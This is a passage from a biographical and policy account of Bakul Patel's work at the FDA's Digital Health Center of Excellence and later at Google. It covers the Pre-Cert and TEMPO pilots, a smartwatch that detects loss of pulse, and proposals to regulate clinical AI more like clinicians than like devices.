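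The center opened in September 2020 with Patel as director. Medtech Insight's *Head Of New Digital Health Center Looking For A Few Good FDA Staff* describes it as a repository of information for regulators and industry on technologies such as wearable wellness products, a description closer to Patel's version than to Gottlieb's. Patel wanted to hire highly specialized people. He conceded the FDA might not match private-sector pay, but it could offer them a chance to shape how the country regulated digital health.

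The pandemic had already forced the FDA to relax some of its rules. *Advancing digital health* (Kadakia, Patel and Shah, December 2020) explained the temporary policies. During the emergency, the agency would not object if companies distributed certain low-risk apps for psychiatric disorders without a 510(k). Makers of some non-invasive monitors, such as blood pressure systems, could make limited changes to let more patients be monitored away from the clinic. They could change how a device displayed a reading, but changing how it acquired the signal could create undue risk.

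All three authors worked at the FDA, so the article is an official explanation, not an independent assessment. It is still useful because they were candid about one weakness. The agency would learn little from the experience unless someone collected and shared data on how the products performed, and the authors could only urge developers to do so.

Under Patel the center issued the 2021 action plan on machine learning, the FDA agreed on its joint principles with Canada and the UK, and the Pre-Cert work continued. This was a respectable output for a unit less than two years old, though much of it continued projects Patel had begun in earlier posts. The center made less visible progress on its wider ambition, and in May 2022 Patel was still recommending that the FDA take its digital health experience beyond CDRH.

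### A promotion and a departure

In February 2022 the FDA promoted Patel from director of the center to chief digital health officer for global strategy and innovation. On 30 April he announced on LinkedIn that he was leaving the agency. Medtech Insight's *FDA's Digital Health Guru Stepping Away From Agency* gives the same date.

The timing surprised many people, and Patel said the news had shocked his colleagues and saddened him too. He said he left when he did partly because in another six months to a year he would have been too involved in the new job to want to leave. He was ready for "something bigger" but did not yet know what. He wanted to help companies decide where to invest and how to deal with regulators, and to keep working with regulators abroad. He also cared about equity and access to health care, which he saw as a global issue he could do more about from outside the FDA.

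When the interview appeared on 9 May, Patel expected to start a private-sector job within weeks. He was considering several prospects, none of which would require him to leave Maryland. Later that month he announced that he was going to Google.

Patel also told Al-Faruque that he felt "the mission was accomplished", because the FDA had built the right policies and created the right programs. He said he didn't like to start a task without finishing it. Pre-Cert, however, was unfinished. At a conference shortly before the interview, experts had praised the pilot but said it could go no further without Congress.

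Patel's claim that the mission was accomplished is reasonable if the mission was to do what the FDA could do by itself. By 2022 the agency had a function-based policy for apps, an international vocabulary and a working center. The changes he considered necessary for continuous oversight were now up to Congress, and he would have had no vote on them even if he had stayed. But the claim doesn't fit Pre-Cert, the most ambitious of the programs he listed in his farewell post, because the agency declared that program impractical under existing law four months after he made the claim.

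### The center after Patel and the TEMPO pilot

Troy Tazbaz, a former executive at the software company Oracle, became the center's director in early 2023 and left in early 2025. The center has continued since he and Patel left, at least as the digital health section of the FDA's website. In 2026 that section included the agency's newest digital health pilot, the *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*.

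TEMPO stands for Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes. The FDA announced it in December 2025 as part of a deregulatory drive under Marty Makary, then its commissioner, according to pharmaphorum's *Dexcom is first to join FDA/CMS health tech pilot*. It works alongside ACCESS, a ten-year payment program in which Medicare rewards measurable improvements in patients with chronic conditions. According to the law firm Duane Morris, if the FDA has not authorized a device for the proposed use, its maker can ask the agency to exercise enforcement discretion during the pilot. In practice, this can exempt the device from premarket authorization requirements. In return, the maker must collect, monitor and report data on how the device performs in real use.

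On 22 July 2026 the FDA named Dexcom, which makes continuous glucose monitors, as the first participant in the TEMPO pilot. Dexcom's Glucose Health Program uses AI to combine glucose readings with information such as diet, sleep and physical activity. Dexcom intends it to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and it may also help people with prediabetes control their blood sugar. The FDA will continue to evaluate the program for this use during the pilot. It plans to accept up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, or roughly 40 in total, compared with nine in Pre-Cert.

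The FDA's July announcement does not mention Pre-Cert, so any link between the two is an inference. Both pilots allow some evidence to be collected after sale instead of before, as Patel had wanted. But under TEMPO, the FDA selects a particular device for a particular use, and considers the risk to patients, the likely benefit and the maker's plan for collecting data. It does not appraise a company as a whole in order to give its products lighter review. TEMPO also avoids the legal obstacle that stopped Pre-Cert, because it relies on enforcement discretion, which the FDA already has. For the same reason, Dexcom's place in the pilot is not marketing authorization.

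## Work and published views at Google since 2022

### The job

Patel announced his new job at Google on LinkedIn on 16 May 2022, about two weeks after saying he was leaving the FDA. Google confirmed the hire and said he would report to Linda Peters, vice president of quality, regulatory and safety at Google Health, according to MedTech Dive. His stated task was to help build a unified digital health and regulatory strategy.

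Patel also hoped to use the job to reach populations that health care has long overlooked, and to use digital information to predict disease before symptoms appear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Google Health hires FDA's former digital health chief to lead global strategy*. He told the news site Stat that he would be able to influence the uptake of AI tools in developing countries as well as in the United States.

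Google's health work needed some unifying. The company had dissolved its Google Health division in August 2021 and spread the staff across other projects, and its head had left, according to The Verge's *Google hires former FDA digital health leader*. The Google Health name stayed in use, as in Peters's title. By then, Google's health products included Fitbit wearables, sleep tracking on a smart home display, a search tool for patient records and AI that reads retinal scans. Only some of these functions would count as medical devices, so a common approach to regulators was clearly useful.

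Patel still held the post in July 2026, according to his profile on Google Research. The profile credits him with having "authored" the international risk framework for software and calls him the architect of both Pre-Cert and the FDA's framework for machine learning. The first claim is too generous, since an IMDRF working group chaired by Patel produced the framework.

### Moving between regulators and Alphabet

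The Verge called Patel the latest person to enter a "new revolving door" between federal agencies and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, had been a senior adviser at Alphabet. Karen DeSalvo, Google's chief health officer, had led ONC, the federal office that coordinates health information technology. Fierce Healthcare also named Amy Abernethy, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA who went to Verily, another Alphabet company. Neither outlet accused Patel of breaking any rule.

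Federal law allows such moves but restricts what former officials may do afterwards. Section 207 of Title 18 of the US Code permanently bars them from representing a new employer before the government on a specific matter, such as one company's application, that they worked on personally and substantially. For two years, they also may not do so on specific matters that were under their responsibility in their final year in government. Officials above a certain pay level must also wait a year before contacting their old agency to seek official action for someone else.

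These restrictions cover contact with the government, so they generally leave a former official free to advise an employer internally. The permanent ban also doesn't normally cover general policy, which was most of what Patel was known for at the FDA.

### Two papers from Google teams

Google Research lists Patel as a co-author of *Safety principles for medical summarization using generative AI*, published in Nature Medicine in 2024. Patel and his co-authors use MedLM, Google's language model for medicine, as their example. A fluent summary of a patient's record could still harm the patient if it left out a drug allergy. They propose building on existing safety standards and guidance, and developing new methods for the risks particular to language models.

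The other paper, *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, published in *Nature* in 2025, describes a smartwatch that detects when its wearer's pulse stops and calls for help. Shah and Sunshine (2025) name 37 contributors, including Patel. They also mention quality and regulatory teams, and he probably contributed through that work, but his own contribution is not on record.

Capturing a few hundred cardiac arrests as they happened would have taken millions of person-years, so the researchers had patients wear the watch while their implanted defibrillators were tested. During such a test, doctors put the heart into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that produces no pulse, and the defibrillator then shocks it back to normal. The pulse signal during fibrillation looked much like the signal from an arm with a tourniquet on it, so the team could use tourniquets to collect data from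 many more people.

The finished watch checks for a sudden drop in its optical pulse signal while the arm is still. A machine learning model then estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped, and additional light sensors check for a weak pulse. If all three stages indicate a lost pulse, the watch prompts the wearer twice for a response. If the wearer does not respond for 35 seconds, the watch tries to call emergency services.

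In simulated arrests, again using tourniquets, the watch detected 67.23 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 64.32 to 70.05). In two studies of everyday wear, it made one unintended emergency call per 21.67 user-years. At that rate, a million wearers would have about 46,000 unintended calls a year. The rate is uncertain, however. Shah and Sunshine describe the result as "only 1 errant call", and if it comes from a single event, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

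They argue that some false alarms are acceptable because unwitnessed cardiac arrest is so often fatal. Around Seattle, 20 percent of people survive an arrest that someone witnesses, compared with 4 percent when nobody does. They calculate from this that turning six unwitnessed arrests into witnessed ones would save one life. This is optimistic for a watch, because missing a third of cases raises the number of arrests needed to save one life from six to about nine, and a watch can't start chest compressions as a bystander can.

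The FDA cleared the feature in February 2025 (Shi, 2025, *Loss of Pulse Detection has received U.S. FDA clearance*). Google listed it as available in 16 countries in August 2026. Evidence from real arrests is still limited. Van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026), in *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, believed theirs was the first detailed description of a smartwatch detecting a spontaneous arrest. They noted that developers had trained such algorithms largely on simulated or artificially induced arrests.

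### Designs for checking medical AI with AI agents

Google Research also lists six short technical descriptions under Patel's name. At least one appeared in Technical Disclosure Commons, a repository where companies publish inventions so that nobody else can patent them. The abstracts describe designs but include no test results, so they are better evidence of which subjects Patel works on than of whether the designs work.

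One design addresses the problem that a fixed set of test questions can't anticipate how a conversation with a medical chatbot will develop. An AI agent plays a patient and talks to the chatbot. A second agent, acting as a medical or regulatory expert, scores the replies against a rubric. A third looks for patterns in the failures and creates new, more difficult "patients" to probe them, and the cycle repeats. The approach could find failures that a person reading transcripts would miss. But if the judging agent has the same blind spots as the chatbot, both could accept the same wrong answer, so someone would still have to check the judge's scores against those of human experts.

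Two of the designs deal with software that keeps changing, the problem Patel worked on at the FDA. In one, a company maps the links between its code, data, infrastructure and regulatory requirements, then traces a proposed change through the map to see what it needs to retest. In the other, the company attacks a copy of its application to find weaknesses while monitoring the live version for anomalies, and keeps the findings from both as evidence of compliance.

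The remaining three use AI agents to investigate possible drug side effects, to help manage quality, and to interview developers and draft their product documents. In the drug safety and quality designs, a person makes the final decision.

### Where plans for changes fall short

On 10 February 2025, Patel argued to a Tokyo forum for government, industry and universities that generative AI should be treated differently. The program, *SaMD 産学官連携サブフォーラム2025* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW), lists him as an online speaker on US regulation of AI-based SaMD. *Japan Update*, a presentation by ministry official Ueno, gives the same date and a matching theme.

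His slides were almost certainly Google's *Regulating AI/ML-SaMD in the US*, which Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences has posted. The deck doesn't name a speaker, but its title closely matches that of his talk. Its cover is dated July 2024, but it cites web pages last visited in January 2025, about two weeks before the forum.

The deck contrasts predictive AI, which does a defined task such as recognizing something in a scan, with generative AI, which can have a much broader purpose and produce outputs nobody can fully predict. It includes an example from a JAMA article by Howell, Corrado and DeSalvo, in which the same model writes very different notes for a specialist and for a patient's mother. Device regulation starts from a product's intended use, so if a product can be used for almost anything, reviewers have no clear list of tasks to test.

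A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets a maker carry out agreed changes without a new submission, does little to solve this. The deck lists four limits:

- A PCCP is generally unsuitable for changes that bring new risks, a new purpose or new types of input data.
- The FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes.
- The agency has limited capability to assess systems that learn continuously.
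- A PCCP can make the original submission more complex and its review longer.

The first limit is deliberate, because the FDA never meant a plan to cover a change of purpose. This limit matters most for generative AI. The maker of a skin-lesion program can promise to add new cameras and test each one, but a new version of a language model may behave differently on thousands of tasks, including some the maker never thought to list. The fourth limit is an ordinary trade-off in which a maker does more work at the start to avoid later submissions.

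### Regulating AI like clinicians

Patel had already published an alternative with David Blumenthal, a physician who had once led ONC. Their *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* appeared in NEJM AI on 12 July 2024, according to Okiyama's talk on generative AI and medical software, *生成AIとSaMDの現状* (沖山, 2024). That September, Harvard Business Review published *How to Regulate Generative AI in Health Care*, apparently by the same pair. The Google deck cites both articles and quotes the central idea, to regulate clinical applications of generative AI "less like devices and more like clinicians".

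The deck lists six elements without elaborating on them. They correspond to stages in a doctor's career:

1. The AI receives specialized training in clinical practice, much as a doctor does in residency.
2. It passes relevant clinical exams.
3. It works under a clinician's oversight.
4. It goes through regular updates, retesting and reevaluation.
5. Someone, presumably the developer or the hospital, reports to the authorities on the quality of its care.
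6. The public can see the results of its evaluations.

Retesting is the most useful of the six. A PCCP requires the maker to predict its changes, while a retest only has to show whether the new version is still good enough. The proposal also avoids a weakness of Pre-Cert, because examiners would test the AI itself. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace checks on how each product performed in the clinic.

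Exams are less convincing. A doctor who passes one has also spent years with patients, so the exam only has to sample what the doctor knows. An AI can score well on exam questions and still mishandle a confused patient or an incomplete record. Supervision also has a practical problem, because a clinician who carefully checks every output saves little time, but provides little protection if they stop checking.

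Another difference is that a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while a bad doctor harms only their own patients. Quality reports would therefore have to reach the authorities quickly, and someone would need the power to suspend a model everywhere at once. In the United States, state boards license doctors, while the FDA regulates devices nationally. A national license for AI would probably need an act of Congress, as a full version of Pre-Cert would have.

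Okiyama, a doctor who founded the Japanese medical AI company Aillis, presented the proposal favorably at another of the Japanese forums in September 2024. He argued that generative AI had no route into wide clinical use under Japan's device law or its law on medical practice, and that no other country had such a route yet. He has a commercial interest in new routes, though his company had already won ordinary approval for an AI throat camera after about five years of development and testing.

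Similar ideas have come from people with no apparent link to Patel. Bressman and colleagues suggested licensing medical AI the way advanced practitioners are licensed. In an editorial on that proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called it "a clever thought experiment" that could replace or complement FDA clearance. In *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations*, the Society of General Internal Medicine asks developers to hold their tools to the standards expected of clinical staff. It also says that tools must give users obvious ways to verify the output, which treats AI more as an instrument than as a colleague.

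A competing proposal, in *Regulation of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024), is to adapt the federal rules for clinical laboratories, whose quality requirements overlap with those for clinical AI. Much of the oversight would then happen where the AI is used, which helps because the same model may perform differently in two hospitals. But hospitals with few technical staff would find this oversight harder to carry out.

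FDA officials have not gone as far as Patel. They wrote in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) that regulation would have to adapt to AI's particular challenges. The agency had by then authorized almost 1,000 AI-enabled devices. A year later, the United States had still not decided how to regulate AI in health care, according to the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026). The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI had issued recommendations that left most compliance work to individual facilities.

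### "Regulate real-world effects, not scientific progress"

The National Institute of Health Sciences has posted a second slide deck by Patel, *Approaches for AI/GenAI in Healthcare* (2025). It lists his name and job title at Google but no event. It is probably from the fifth of the Japanese forums, in September 2025, because the institute's site has other handouts from that meeting, such as Shimahara's (島原) *生成AI時代のSaMDと規制の在り方*, in what looks like the same numbered series.

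The deck's "Call to Action" slide, near the end, opens with "Regulate real-world effects, not scientific progress". It also recommends focusing on outputs, basing rules on the risk of each use, aligning them internationally and sparing research and development from regulatory burdens. Finally, it recommends that governments weigh AI tools against the human alternatives. The last point is fair for places with few doctors, where the alternative to an imperfect tool may be no care at all.

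Patel's own views are hard to separate from his employer's in this deck. One slide presents "Google's Approach" and cites the company's February 2025 report on responsible AI. Several lines in the call to action have little to do with medicine and read like a technology company's general policy agenda. They cover labeling AI-generated content, "hub-and-spoke" governance (a central body that supports regulators in each sector) and open data for "fair learning". The deck is therefore good evidence of what Patel presents for Google, but the NEJM AI article, which he signed as an author, is better evidence of his own views.

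However, the opening line fits the function-based rules he had promoted at the FDA. Regulating the effects of AI instead of the underlying science extends the same principle from phones to AI models.

The extension is harder to apply because a phone rarely changes a medical app's answers, whereas a general-purpose model produces them. Patel compares the model with an application built on it in a table. The model's broad training data is difficult to govern, and its outputs are hard to explain. The application has a specific use, so its maker can govern the data, explain the results more easily and watch for declining performance. Patel calls for "clear and differentiated obligations" for the companies involved.

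Such a division could leave the application's maker with most of the medical duties and the model's supplier, which may be Google, with fewer. This is partly reasonable, because the application's maker knows the patients and the purpose. But the maker can't inspect a closed model, and an update from the supplier could suddenly change the advice the application gives. The deck's partial answer is model cards, documents in which a developer describes a model's training data, performance, intended use and known limits. A card helps a hospital or software company choose a model, but it doesn't oblige the supplier to warn of changes or to keep the old version running while others retest.

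The deck's last content slide, headed "Out with the old!", says existing approaches "are no longer effective". This is much too sweeping. An earlier slide says PCCPs allow updates while maintaining safety and effectiveness, and the 2024 paper on summarization Patel co-authored recommended building on existing standards. The FDA had also cleared Google's pulse detector through its existing process earlier that year.
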